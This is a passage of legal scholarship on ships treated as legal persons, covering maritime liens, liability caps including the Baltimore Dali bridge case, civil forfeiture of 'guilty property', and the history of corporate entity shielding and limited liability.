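The House of Lords went much further in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1998). In 1987 the *Indian Grace* was carrying artillery shells from Sweden to India when a fire broke out in the hold. The crew threw some shells overboard, and fire and water damaged the rest. India's government sued the shipping company in Cochin over the missing shells and won a few thousand pounds. It also sued in England for the whole cargo, worth about £2.6 million. An English statute bars a claimant who has won abroad from suing the same party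 again over the same matter. India argued that the parties were different because it had sued a company in Cochin and a ship in London.

Lord Steyn held that an action in rem is a lawsuit against the owners from the moment the court has jurisdiction. He said that the ship had always been a fictional defendant, and compared legal fictions to scaffolding, which is useful during construction but afterwards only hides the building. The facts of the case supported his view, because India had begun its English case by serving papers on the *Indian Endurance*, another ship of the same company, which had carried none of the shells. English law lets claimants do this in many cases, which makes sense if the aim is to reach the owner but not if the ship itself is considered at fault.

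The English view is hard to reconcile with the rule on innocent buyers, however. In England too, a collision lien follows the ship to a buyer who knew nothing about it, as the Privy Council held in 1851 in the case of the steamer *Bold Buccleugh*. The lawsuit then reaches an owner who had nothing to do with the accident. The Lords did not have to address this in 1998, because a claim for damaged cargo carries no maritime lien under English law.

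### Why judges called ships persons

The modest reading of actions in rem, which Alexander and colleagues support, does not explain *The China*. The owners were known, and their lawyer argued the case up to the Supreme Court. The court assumed they were not personally liable but still took their money, so personifying the ship did more than provide a defendant when the owners could not be found.

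But Alexander and colleagues are right that the ship did not acquire rights. Anderson notes that American courts have never let a ship sue in its own name. In 1869 the Supreme Court refused to let a steamboat appeal. In terms of Kurki's bundle, the ship could owe money and commit wrongs but needed its owner for almost everything else.

In *Normative Transplants*, Leshem (2026) gives a cultural explanation for the ship's legal personality, arguing that nineteenth-century American judges borrowed it from literature and everyday speech, and that influential twentieth-century judges traced it to religion. Leshem calls this movement of a concept from one set of norms to another a "normative transplant", and concludes that even a legal person created for practical reasons can have roots outside law.

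The judges' language supports this. Anderson quotes Justice Brown's opinion in *Tucker v. Alexandroff* (1902), in which a ship "is born when she is launched" and receives her name in a baptism. Before that she is "a mere congeries of wood and iron". The description mattered to the case, because the court had to decide whether a Russian conscript, sent to Philadelphia to help man a cruiser still under construction there, had deserted from a ship. The majority held that he had, since the cruiser was already in the water.

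The cultural account explains the courts' vocabulary better than their decisions. English judges had read much the same poems, and English sailors also called a ship "she", yet the English courts tied the ship's liability to its owner's. Something else must have led the American courts to decide otherwise, and Evarts's argument about security for victims is a good candidate.

*The Ship, the Slave, the Legal Person* (Mawani 2022) compares how the same judges treated ships and enslaved people. Chief Justice John Marshall and Justice Story treated ships as capable of making contracts and of being punished. They also heard appeals about the illegal slave trade and about people who had escaped from slavery, where the question was whether a human being was a person or property. They never discussed the legal status of ships and of enslaved people together. Mawani's comparison is a useful warning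 against assuming that legal personhood raises an entity's status. Although a ship could not suffer, one that could be punished but could not sue was formally in much the same position as an enslaved person.

Anderson offers an economic explanation. Before companies were easy to form, a merchant ship gave its investors most of what a company later would. They could sell their shares without the other owners' consent, unlike partners in an ordinary business. A captain ran the ship, and in port an agent called the ship's husband looked after it. The ship's identity survived changes of owner, and even the gradual replacement of every plank. It could also have something like property. In 2001 a federal appeals court treated a boat's fishing permit as part of the boat, so a creditor with a lien on the boat had a lien on the permit too.

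Anderson calls this arrangement the "sea corporation" and thinks it solved the same problems as the business corporation, but through property law instead of contract. He finds no evidence that one descended from the other. He also thinks maritime law was better in one respect, because admiralty ranks accident victims ahead of suppliers and company law generally does not. It does so because a supplier can charge more for the risk of the owner's insolvency or refuse to deal, whereas an injured stranger has not agreed to take that risk.

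The comparison works well for an owner with one ship and a crew. It is weaker for a business with three ships, a warehouse and a bank balance, because maritime law ties each ship's creditors to that ship. A ship also cannot decide to buy another ship. Anderson accepts that the ship never became a general form of business organisation, but his account shows that lawyers could get many of the effects of a separate company from rules about a thing and the claims on it, without settling whether the thing was a person.

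Davies (2000), in *In Defense of Unpopular Virtues*, argues that personification is still worth having even though any shipowner can now form a company. The firm that owns a ship is often not the firm that runs its business. Suppose an importer's coffee arrives ruined by seawater. A charterer that has since gone bankrupt issued the bill of lading, which serves as a receipt for the cargo and records the terms of carriage, and the shipowner never signed it. Under the American doctrine of ratification, a ship that leaves with the cargo on board is treated as having accepted the bill, so the importer can arrest the ship even though the owner was not a party to the contract.

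Critics object to this result, in which the ship is liable and its owner is not. Davies defends it because it places the loss on the businesses best able to decide who should bear it. The owner can check the charterer's credit, demand a deposit or write an indemnity into the charter, while the importer may not know there is a charterer. This is a good argument for making the ship liable for the cargo, but less clearly one for calling the ship a person, since Congress could give the importer a lien on the ship without mentioning personality.

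### The 1851 cap and the Baltimore bridge

Recovery in an action in rem is limited to the value of the ship. The Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 lets an owner who is sued personally ask for a similar limit. Congress wanted to help American shipowners compete with British ones, whose liability Parliament had limited since 1734. Shareholders now have broadly similar protection, but a shipowner has to ask a court for it.

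After an accident, the owner files a petition in a federal court and puts up security for the value of the ship and the freight it was earning. The judge stops all other lawsuits over the accident and orders everyone with a claim to bring it in that court. If the claimants prove negligence, the owner must show that the negligence occurred without its "privity or knowledge". For a company, this means the knowledge of its responsible managers, not of every sailor. If the owner succeeds, the claimants share only that security. Otherwise, they can pursue all of the owner's assets.

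The ship is valued after the accident, so a worse wreck leaves a smaller fund. The *Titanic*'s owners asked an American court to limit their liability to less than $100,000, roughly the value of the recovered lifeboats and the money the voyage had earned. In the 1930s, after a fire on the liner *Morro Castle* killed more than 130 people, Congress added a minimum fund for deaths and injuries, based on the ship's tonnage.

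On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power as it left Baltimore and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six construction workers. On 1 April the owner, Grace Ocean, and the manager, Synergy Marine, both Singaporean companies, petitioned to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. They calculated this cap by subtracting repair and salvage costs from the ship's value of up to $90 million and adding about $1 million in freight.

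The losses were far larger. Skene and Richer (2024), in *Ship owner in Baltimore bridge collapse agrees to pay $102 million*, reported an early estimate of nearly $2 billion for a new bridge, and Maryland has since more than doubled that estimate. According to Claims Journal's *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of All Economic Loss Claims* (2026), one insurer alleged that a port terminal operator had lost more than $40 million, which alone would have used up almost the whole fund. A propane supplier complained that its lorries had to drive 30 miles further to cross the river.

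No court decided whether the cap applied, because the companies settled the big claims first. In October 2024 they agreed to pay the federal government almost all of the $103 million it had asked for, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit*. They also settled with the workers' families for undisclosed sums. Maryland's claim was due for trial on 1 June 2026, but the companies completed a settlement with the state on 12 May for $2.25 billion, more than fifty times the cap, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). The companies admitted no wrongdoing.

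The companies had good reason to avoid a trial. Federal investigators had traced the blackout to a single loose signal wire and concluded that the disaster was preventable. The Justice Department had alleged poor maintenance. If a judge had found that the companies' managers knew about the poor maintenance, the cap would not have applied, and the companies would have been liable for the full losses. The state says that it looked at the companies' resources and insurance limits and got as much as it could. So the amount it recovered seems to have been limited by the money and insurance available rather than by the value of the damaged ship.

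WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026) reported that the settlement's terms could return part of the $2.25 billion to the companies. Maryland is still pursuing the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, which the investigators also blamed. The *Dali*'s owner and manager sued Hyundai too, lost in a federal court in Pennsylvania, and have appealed, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*.

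Smaller claimants did much worse. On 25 August 2026 Judge James Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims for lost income, including those of dockworkers who had no ships to unload. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* says he relied on a 1927 Supreme Court case, *Robins Dry Dock*, in which a company that had hired a ship could not recover its lost profits after a dry dock damaged the propeller. Under that rule, people can claim economic losses from negligence only if the accident damaged their own property. Simpson's (2026) *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* lists the surviving claims: the city can claim for a water main under the river, the county can try to prove a property interest in the damaged shoreline, and four cargo claims can go ahead. The dockworkers lost because they did not own any part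 of the bridge, so they would have lost even without the 1851 Act.

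## Confiscating guilty property from innocent owners

A creditor who arrests a ship can take only what he is owed. But if someone uses a $50,000 boat to smuggle cigarettes, the government can take the boat, sell it and keep all the money, even if it lost only $100 in tax. Lawyers call this forfeiture, and it exists to punish or prevent crime, not to compensate a victim.

In criminal forfeiture, a court takes property from a convicted person as part of the sentence. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself, in an action in rem, and need not charge anybody. American judges justified this by treating the property as the offender. The state may confiscate such "guilty property" because it was used in an offence, even if the owner did nothing wrong.

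### Two brigs accused of piracy

An 1819 Act of Congress let the navy seize any armed ship whose crew had attacked or unlawfully searched another vessel. A court could then order the ship sold and divide the money between the government and the captors.

In August 1822 the U.S. Navy captured the *Palmyra*, a Spanish privateer (a privately owned warship licensed to attack enemy shipping). Her licence was for a 93-ton schooner under a different captain, but she was a 160-ton brig, and her crew had plundered two American vessels. The claimants' lawyer argued that the government had to convict the crew of piracy before it could take the ship. Justice Story rejected this argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Palmyra* (1827). Under the old common law, a felon lost his goods because of his conviction, so the Crown had to prove the conviction. But when a statute made the property itself forfeit,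 Story wrote, "the thing is here primarily considered as the offender". He added that Congress's Act set no personal punishment for lesser acts of aggression, so if the government needed a conviction first, it could never take a ship for them.

The claimants still got the brig back. The justices were divided on whether the evidence justified taking her, so the lower court's order to return her stood. They agreed only that the navy had good grounds for suspicion, and cancelled the $10,288 in damages that the lower court had awarded the claimants.

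The *Malek Adhel*, an ordinary trading ship with a cannon on board, left New York in June 1840 under Captain Joseph Nunez, bound for Guaymas on the Gulf of California. Nunez forgot to wind his chronometer, the clock sailors used to work out longitude, so he fired a blank at a British ship and made her crew lend him theirs. He fired on an American brig and asked for lamp oil, though he had a year's supply. One night in August he fired at a Portuguese brig, sent armed men aboard and charged her captain twenty dollars for the shot. His men also took a jar of sweetmeats and a dog. When the *Malek Adhel* reached Brazil, her crew refused to work until they had seen the American consul, and the US Navy seized her.

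The government admitted that the owners, a New York firm, had never authorised any of this, but the U.S. Supreme Court still upheld the brig's forfeiture in *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel*. Justice Story accepted that wood and iron cannot commit a crime, but he adopted Chief Justice Marshall's reasoning that a crew animates a ship and that she acts through her master. He disregarded the owners' innocence because seizing the ship was "the only adequate means of suppressing the offence or wrong", or of securing compensation for the victim. Compensation can't justify this forfeiture, because the Portuguese captain had no share in the proceeds. The remaining justification is suppression, which is plausible for ships that could escape with their crews. Later judges added the argument that losing ships would make owners more careful.

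The same firm owned the cargo and got it back. The 1819 Act mentioned only the vessel, and Story refused to extend a penalty beyond the statute's wording. He added that international law generally did not allow cargo to be confiscated unless its owner had taken part in the wrong. The owners' innocence therefore helped save their cargo, though not their ship.

### Distilleries, a taxi and a yacht

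Congress also used forfeiture on land, mainly to protect its taxes on alcohol. In 1878 the Supreme Court let the government take a distillery because the tenant had broken the revenue laws, although the landlord claimed to be innocent. In a 1921 case, a dealer who had sold a taxi on credit and still held the title lost the taxi because someone had used it to move untaxed spirits. The justices conceded that the dealer's argument had some force, but thought the rule too well established to disturb. They suggested that Congress was enlisting "the care and responsibility" of owners to help enforce the law, an early form of the argument that forfeiture makes owners careful.

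The U.S. Supreme Court set out that argument more fully in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974). In 1971 Pearson leased a yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico. The next year the police found marijuana on board, and two months later they seized the yacht, worth $19,800. They notified the lessees, who had registered it in their own names and did not contest the seizure. Pearson learned of the seizure only when it tried to repossess the yacht over unpaid rent. By then the government had taken the yacht for official use.

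Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, traced forfeiture back to the deodand. He thought the English customs forfeitures probably combined the deodand tradition with the idea that a wrongdoer could lose the right to own property. American courts had inherited those statutory forfeitures, but deodands had never become part of American common law. The deodand is therefore an ancestor of civil forfeiture and not a legal authority for it.

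Brennan held that Puerto Rico did not have to give the company a hearing before the seizure, because anyone warned in advance could sail the yacht away. It did not have to pay compensation either, because taking the yacht stopped people from using it for drugs again, made the crime less profitable, and might lead leasing companies to choose their customers more carefully. He left room for exceptions when the property had been stolen from its owner or the owner had done everything reasonable to prevent the crime, since taking it would then be hard to justify. The company had not tried to show that it had done everything reasonable.

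### How much the state can take

In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court moved away from the reasoning that if a thing is guilty, its value should not matter. Richard Austin had sold two grams of cocaine from his body shop in South Dakota, and the federal government sued to take both the shop and his mobile home. The government argued that the constitutional ban on excessive fines applied only to criminal cases. The Court held that the ban also covered civil forfeitures that served partly as punishment, and that forfeiture had always punished owners in part, if only for carelessness.

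Justice Scalia agreed with the result but would have asked how closely the property was connected to the crime, not what it was worth. On his view, the government could take a drug dealer's scales even if they were made of gold, but not a building in which one sale happened to take place. In a 1998 case about unreported cash, the Court instead barred forfeitures of amounts "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. In 2019 it held that the ban on excessive fines binds the states too.

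The Supreme Court is now considering how this applies to an aeroplane. In April 2012 Alaska state troopers found 72 cans of beer in a passenger's cargo on a Cessna that Ken Jouppi was about to fly to Beaver, a village of 48 people that bans alcohol. According to *Trump Admin to Defend Plane Seizure Over Beer in Supreme Court Case* (Silverman, 2026), Jouppi was sentenced to three days in jail for a misdemeanour and still pays to store the plane. Alaska law also required the court to take the plane, which was worth $95,000.

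NPR's *Supreme Court justices seem split over fine for a beer-carrying plane* (2026) described the argument on 1 December. Chief Justice Roberts stressed how much harm alcohol does in isolated villages. Justice Gorsuch objected that under Alaska's reading a pilot could lose his livelihood over one beer. Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett wondered whether the state courts should first establish more facts, such as whether Jouppi knew about all the beer. The Court has not yet ruled. Because Jouppi was convicted, its decision may do little to clarify the law on innocent owners.

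### The wife's half of the Pontiac

Tina and John Bennis bought a Pontiac together for $600. John used it to meet a prostitute in Detroit, and Michigan took the car as a public nuisance. Tina argued that the state could not take her half because she had not known how John was using the car. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, five to four, in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996).

Chief Justice Rehnquist relied on a long line of earlier cases. In *Austin* the Court had suggested that its 1921 taxi decision left open whether the government could take property from a truly innocent owner. According to the Federalist Society's *Forfeiting Reason*, Rehnquist called this a mistake and said the earlier justices had left open only the question of stolen property. Even the Justice Department, which supported Michigan, had argued that the Constitution protects an owner who proves that she took all reasonable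 steps to prevent the crime, though it thought Tina Bennis had not.

Congress gave owners more protection than the Court had. Since the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000, an owner in most federal civil cases keeps the property if she proves that she didn't know about the crime, or that she did all she reasonably could to stop it once she found out. Under that rule Tina Bennis would probably have kept her share. But the Act does not bind the states or cover customs and tax cases, where much of the doctrine developed.

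Many states have a similar defence, but owners may wait a long time to use it. In February 2019 police in Alabama stopped Halima Culley's son, found marijuana and a loaded handgun, and seized the car, which belonged to her. A few days later, police in another town seized Lena Sutton's car after finding methamphetamine while her friend was driving it. Both women won as innocent owners, Culley after 20 months and Sutton after 15. They argued that the Constitution entitled them to an early hearing on whether the police could keep the cars until the forfeiture cases were decided.

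In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against the two women. Justice Kavanaugh held that the state must provide a timely forfeiture hearing, but not a separate preliminary one. He pointed out that neither woman had pressed for a quick decision. Culley had taken six months to answer the state's complaint and another year to raise her defence.

Justice Gorsuch joined the majority, but doubted whether modern civil forfeiture was constitutional at all. Courts had allowed ships to be forfeited because the ship, crew and owners might be beyond their reach, and he asked how that could justify taking a car when the police have already arrested the driver. He compared the modern practice to the deodand, which also took property from people who had done nothing wrong.

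### Could the owner have prevented it?

The argument that forfeiture makes owners more careful depends on whether they could have prevented the crime. Suppose a company leases out 100 yachts worth $20,000 each, and the police seize one a year for drugs, so the company loses $20,000 a year. If a $50 check on each customer would halve the seizures, the company would spend $5,000 to save $10,000. But if no check can pick out smugglers, the company will add $200 to each customer's annual rent, and the same number of yachts will carry drugs.

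The owners of the *Malek Adhel* may have been able to prevent the offence. The first mate testified that their captain, Nunez, did not know how to manage a chronometer and spoke too little English to direct the crew. A firm that expected to lose its ship might have interviewed him more thoroughly. But the Court did not look into this, and the firm would have lost the brig even if it had chosen its captain carefully. Tina Bennis could have done much less, because she owned the car jointly with her husband and had no right to stop him from driving it. Culley could have refused to lend her son a car, but few parents would think that a reasonable precaution against marijuana.

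One reason to take property from people like Bennis is that a criminal could otherwise put his car in his wife's name, and she could claim to know nothing. The Supreme Court accepted in 1926 that a state could avoid such disputes by ignoring whether the owner was innocent. That makes cases easier for prosecutors, but honest owners lose their property.

A defence for owners who took reasonable care, like the one Brennan left open, would keep most of the pressure on leasing companies to prevent misuse of their property. The defence Congress chose puts less pressure on them, because an owner who asks no questions may never learn of the illegal use. Judges can narrow the defence by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a merely careless owner still keeps the property.

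### Who keeps the money

In *Calero-Toledo*, Brennan found it reassuring that government officials, not self-interested private parties, decided what to seize. But officials can profit too, and early customs collectors could claim a share of what they seized. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *McLane v. United States*, a collector's executor claimed half the forfeiture of the *Good Friends*, a ship the collector had seized in 1812. The Treasury softened the early system by returning most of the property whose owners asked for mercy.

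In the 1970s and 1980s, Congress extended civil forfeiture to the proceeds of drug crimes and to property used to commit or facilitate them, and many states followed. Federal forfeitures brought in $2.5 billion in 2018. Justice Sotomayor noted in her *Culley* dissent that in 32 states and the federal system, the money goes to the agencies that seize the property. In one survey, more than 60% of police agencies said they depended on this money.

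Letting police departments keep the revenue from forfeited property seems to have changed what they do. Sotomayor cited a 2019 study which found that, in states where departments could keep the revenue, police seized more non-drug property from Black and Hispanic arrestees as local budget deficits grew. That is better evidence than the total amount seized, which could also rise because of more crime. Undercover officers have also posed as drug sellers instead of buyers, which lets them seize the buyer's cash rather than drugs the department cannot sell.

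Gorsuch and Sotomayor both repeated an estimate that up to 80% of civil forfeitures involve no conviction. The estimate comes from a brief supporting Culley and Sutton, and the lack of a conviction does not show that the owner was innocent. An opinion article, *Your car can be guilty, even when you're not* (Rogers, 2026), cites a study that found prosecutors never charged the owner in about a quarter of the Alabama cases it examined.

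Delay also helps the police, because people need their cars. Drivers in Detroit alleged that Wayne County demanded $900 to return a car after a first seizure, $1,800 after a second and $2,700 after a third. An owner who refused to pay had to attend at least four meetings with prosecutors, usually without seeing a judge, and lost the car if she missed one.

Some officials have since given up some of this power. The Drug Enforcement Administration ended its programme of searching airline passengers for cash in January 2025, after a critical report by the Justice Department's inspector general, according to Cushing's *civil asset forfeiture*. In 2026 Colorado became the second state to give owners a right to a lawyer when police seize their property (Reason, *Colorado becomes second state to create right to an attorney*, 2026). Owners of cheap cars and small sums of cash gain the most from this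 right, since hiring a lawyer could cost them more than the police took.

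## How corporations got separate property and limited liability

American judges held that a ship could owe money and commit wrongs, but a ship owned little beyond itself. A company can own land, machines and a bank account, and it pays its debts out of them. Lawyers and legislators developed this arrangement gradually over about six centuries. Limited liability, now its best-known part, came last for ordinary English companies.

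### What separate property does

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each put £50,000 into a new bakery company. The company spends the £150,000 on ovens and a van, and it also owes a flour mill £60,000. The ovens belong to the company, so Ana cannot take one home, but she can sell her shares.

Now suppose Ben stops repaying a personal loan. His lender can take his shares, but it has no right to the ovens, which remain available to pay the mill. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, call this protection entity shielding and describe three strengths of it. It is weak in an ordinary partnership, where the mill would be paid first, but the lender could then claim Ben's third of the remaining £90,000, and the partners might have to sell the ovens to raise that £30,000. It is strong in a company, where neither Ben nor his lender can force a sale. It is complete in a charity,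 where the personal creditors of the managers and beneficiaries have no claim on the charity's assets.

Limited liability protects the owners from the company's creditors. If a fire destroys the uninsured ovens and leaves the company with £20,000, the mill loses £40,000. It cannot collect that from Ana, even if she owns a house, so she loses only the £50,000 she put in.

The company also continues after its members die. If Chloe dies, her shares pass to her heirs, and the bakery keeps its ovens, lease and debts. In an ordinary English partnership, a partner's death ended the firm.

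### Why contracts were not enough

Entity shielding makes it easier to judge whether a business is a safe borrower. Hansmann and colleagues imagine a medieval merchant who is a partner in a cloth business in Florence, a trading firm in Bruges and a bank in Rome. Without entity shielding, a wool supplier in Florence has to consider the finances of all three, because if the Bruges firm fails, its creditors can claim the merchant's share of the looms in Florence. With entity shielding, the supplier can look mainly at the cloth business, which he understands.

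The owners could try to arrange this by contract. Ben would have to get his bank, his landlord and every other personal creditor to promise to leave the bakery's assets alone. They would probably charge him for the promise, but all three owners would benefit from the bakery's cheaper credit. Each owner would therefore be tempted to leave the promise out of his or her own contracts, and the others could hardly check. With thousands of shareholders who come and go, checking would be hopeless. A rule of property law avoids the problem because it binds Ben's creditors whether or not they agreed to it.

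Hansmann and colleagues think owners can get limited liability by contract much more easily, because the company negotiates its own contracts. The bakery can ask the mill to accept a clause that limits its claim to the company's assets. Many English companies did this before Parliament offered them limited liability, although the courts did not clearly approve the practice until well into the nineteenth century. Some companies put "limited" in their names as a warning.

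This argument covers only people who deal with the company by choice. If the bakery's van runs over a cyclist, she has no contract with the company, so only a legal rule can stop her from claiming Ana's house. Hansmann and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that limited liability towards such victims mattered little to business until recently, and they doubt that it is efficient. Much of the debate about AI agents concerns people in the cyclist's position.

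### How the parts arrived

The idea of a corporate body as a fictitious person came from a dispute about punishment. Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, credits Pope Innocent IV (reigned 1243–1254) with spreading the idea, if not inventing it. The question was whether the Church could excommunicate a whole chapter, the body of clergy attached to a cathedral. Innocent held that it could not, because a chapter had no body or will of its own, so the penalty had to fall on every member. The doctrine therefore had the opposite effect to limited liability, which protects members.

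*Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) traces the idea of the fictitious person further back, to Roman law. But Dewey cites the English historian F. W. Maitland, who found no Roman text that directly called a corporate body a person, let alone a fictitious one.

Entity shielding developed among merchants, as medieval Italian cities gradually gave a partnership's creditors first claim on its assets. The partners still owed the firm's debts personally, which lenders valued. In 1310 Siena, then Europe's leading banking city, cut each partner's liability to a proportional share of the firm's debts. Hansmann and colleagues say the change made it so hard for Sienese firms to borrow that Florence had permanently overtaken them by the time Siena repealed the law in 1342. The Medici, the Florentine banking family, could limit their liability for their foreign branches, but usually did so only for about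 the first two years, while they tested a new manager. They then accepted unlimited liability, apparently because their backing let the branch borrow more cheaply.

The trading companies of the seventeenth century needed far more money for fleets and overseas posts than a few partners could supply. At first they divided the cargo among the investors after each voyage. In 1623 the Dutch government gave the Dutch East India Company perpetual existence. Shareholders could no longer withdraw their money, but they could sell their shares without asking the other owners. The English East India Company copied the arrangement. These companies probably had strong entity shielding, although Hansmann and colleagues say direct evidence is scarce. They infer it mainly from the trade in shares, since investors would have cared more about who joined them if a new shareholder's personal debts could break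 up the firm.

An English company needed a charter from the Crown or Parliament, and Parliament issued only ten new charters between 1630 and 1680. Each charter set whether the company could demand more money from its shareholders, so some companies had full limited liability and others did not.

From the 1680s, businesses that could not get a charter combined a partnership with a trust, under which trustees held the firm's assets for the partners. The trustees' personal creditors could not seize the assets, and investors could trade their shares, although the extent of the partners' liability remained unclear. In 1720 Parliament banned unchartered companies from selling shares, but the authorities tried to enforce the ban only once that century, and Parliament lifted it in 1825.

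In 1811 New York allowed manufacturers to form companies under a general law, without asking the legislature for a charter. Seavoy (1972), in *Laws to Encourage Manufacturing*, describes the law as one of several measures to help local industry in the troubled years around the War of 1812. It was temporary until the legislature made it permanent in 1821. Many firms went bankrupt after 1815, and the courts then had to interpret the law's clause on shareholders' liability. Other states soon passed general laws, many of which barred one company from owning shares in another, partly to stop a few people from taking control at the other shareholders' expense.

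Britain followed in 1844 with an Act that let people incorporate by registering. The Act did not allow limited liability, which Parliament added as an option in 1855, more than a century after it first capped shipowners' liability. Under the Companies Act of 1862, any seven people with a lawful purpose could form a company, with or without limited liability, by signing and registering a memorandum of association.

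This order of events supports the view of Hansmann and colleagues that limited liability mattered less to the rise of the company than people usually assume. Investors had been trading shares for generations before 1855 without being sure that their liability was limited, and California made shareholders pay a proportional share of their company's debts until 1931. Companies could grow large without limited liability, but many unchartered companies went to some trouble to get it by contract, which suggests it still mattered.

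### Aron Salomon's boot company

In *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), the House of Lords considered how far one man could use the 1862 Act to separate himself from his business. Aron Salomon had made boots in Whitechapel, in east London, for over thirty years. His sons worked for him and kept asking for a share in the business. In 1892 he sold it to a new company whose seven members were Salomon, his wife, his daughter and four of his sons.

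The company bought Salomon's business for over £39,000, a price one of the judges put down to "the sanguine expectations of a fond owner". Salomon took £20,000 of it in shares, about £1,000 in cash and £10,000 in debentures. The debentures recorded a debt secured on the company's assets, which put him ahead of its ordinary creditors. Most of the rest paid off the old business's debts. Salomon ended up with 20,001 shares, and the other six members had one each.

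Strikes and a slump in the boot trade soon followed. Salomon and his wife lent the company money. He also borrowed £5,000 from Edmund Broderip, using his debentures as security, and lent that to the company too. When the company failed to pay Broderip's interest in 1893, Broderip sued and the company collapsed. The sale of its assets raised enough to repay him and leave about £1,055. Salomon claimed this under the debentures, which would leave nothing for the unsecured creditors, whom the company owed £7,733 8s 3d.

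The company's liquidator, who was collecting its assets to pay creditors, argued that Salomon should pay them himself. The trial judge agreed because he thought the company was merely Salomon's agent, and an employer has to cover the debts his agent runs up for him. The Court of Appeal reached the same result because it thought Parliament had meant the Act for seven people genuinely in business together, not for one trader and six relatives with a share each.

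The House of Lords reversed the decision. The Act required seven members with at least one share each, and Salomon had complied. Lord Halsbury pointed out a contradiction in the trial judge's reasoning. If the company existed, it owned the business, not Salomon, and if it did not exist, Salomon had no agent. Lord Macnaghten wrote that a company is "at law a different person altogether" from the people who set it up, even if the same people manage it and take the profits.

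Because the company was a separate person, Salomon could be its main owner, managing director and secured lender at once. As a sole trader he would have owed the £7,733 personally. He was poor enough by the time of the appeal to sue as a pauper, so the creditors might not have collected much of that debt, but they would at least have shared the £1,055.

The Lords answered the complaint of unfairness by saying that the creditors had chosen to deal with a limited company and could have looked up who held its shares and debentures. Lord Herschell said that nobody had to trust such a company. Lord Macnaghten thought ordinary suppliers should have priority for recent debts and called the existing position "a great scandal", but he did not think judges could change it. The argument from choice is reasonable for a leather merchant, who could have asked for cash, but not for an accident victim.

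### Twenty taxis in ten companies

Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts despite limited liability, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. In the 1950s and 1960s, New York taxi owners tested when courts would do this. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), decided by the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, the Ackermans had set up 150 companies with two cabs each. Instead of buying insurance, they filed bonds that would pay one injured person up to $5,000. The judge inferred that they set up this arrangement to keep accident victims from claiming the other 149 companies' cabs.

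New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided *Walkovszky v Carlton* in 1966. A cab owned by Seon Cab Corporation had run over John Walkovszky and severely injured him. Seon was one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company had two cabs and carried only the $10,000 of insurance per cab that the law required. Walkovszky sued Carlton and all ten companies, alleging that the companies shared their finances, supplies, repairs, garage and employees.

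Suppose he was owed $100,000 for his injuries. If Seon was a separate company, he could collect the $10,000 of insurance and the sale value of its two cabs, which was probably little because they were apparently mortgaged. If the court treated the ten companies as one business, he could also claim the other eighteen cabs. If Carlton was personally liable, he could claim Carlton's savings and house.

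Judge Fuld wrote for the majority that the complaint against Carlton failed as it stood. To hold him personally liable, Walkovszky had to allege in some detail that Carlton was using the companies to carry on his own personal business, for example by moving his own money in and out of them as it suited him. Splitting the fleet might justify treating the ten companies as one, but it did not make Carlton liable, because a single company with twenty cabs would also have protected its shareholders. Fuld noted that thousands of drivers owned a single cab through a company and carried the same $10,000 minimum insurance. If that was too little, he thought the legislature should raise it.

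Judge Keating dissented. He argued that Carlton and his associates had deliberately kept the companies short of capital and drained their income to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen. He thought legislators had set the minimum insurance so that victims of drivers with little money would get something, not to protect businesses that could easily afford more cover. He relied on a California case about a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool. The company running the pool had almost no assets, and the court was willing to hold one of its organisers personally liable.

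Keating's distinction between a profitable fleet and a poor owner-driver is a fair answer to Fuld's worry about the thousands of small companies. But his rule would leave judges to decide after each accident how much capital a business should have had, and owners could not know the answer in advance. A legislature could settle the question by setting a dollar minimum. If the minimum had been $100,000, Walkovszky would have had little reason to pursue Carlton.

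The court let Walkovszky rewrite his complaint, and in a second decision in 1968, also called *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, four of five appellate judges allowed the new version to go ahead. The fifth thought he had added only vague conclusions. So the 1966 ruling did not permanently protect Carlton, though it made clear that in New York a company's thin funding was not by itself a reason to pierce the veil.

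### Four theories of the corporation

Judges and scholars have long argued about what a company is. Under the concession theory, a company has only the powers that the state gives it. Chief Justice Marshall gave the classic version in 1819, calling the corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible" (quoted in Lamoreaux and Novak's *Introduction* to a volume on American corporations). Dewey links this theory to the rise of national states, whose rulers saw guilds and religious bodies as rivals and wanted all of those groups' powers to depend on official permission.

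Innocent's fiction theory holds that a company is only a name and that only human beings are real persons. People often merge it with the state-grant theory, but Dewey separates the two because someone can believe that a company gets all its powers from the state and still believe that it is real. The group theory treats a company as shorthand for its members and the agreements between them. The real-entity theory, defended by Maitland and the German jurist Otto von Gierke, holds that an organised group has a will of its own, whether or not the state recognises it. Chesterman observes that this last theory appeals more to theorists and sociologists than to judges and legislators.

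Dewey thought that none of these theories could decide a case. He argued that "person" in law means whatever the law makes it mean, just as "dry" means something different for a wine than for a solid. He pointed out that people had used each theory for opposite purposes. Some writers called trade unions real persons to make them pay damages, and others did so to defend them from outside control. To obstruct collective bargaining, opponents of unions described them as only collections of individuals, but the same description protected union funds from lawsuits, because the individual members had no property worth seizing.

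The boot company and taxi cases support him. The Court of Appeal and the House of Lords both treated Salomon's company as something Parliament had made possible, but they disagreed about what Parliament had allowed. Fuld and Keating both described incorporation as a privilege. Fuld concluded that only the legislature could attach conditions to it, while Keating concluded that courts should stop people from abusing it.

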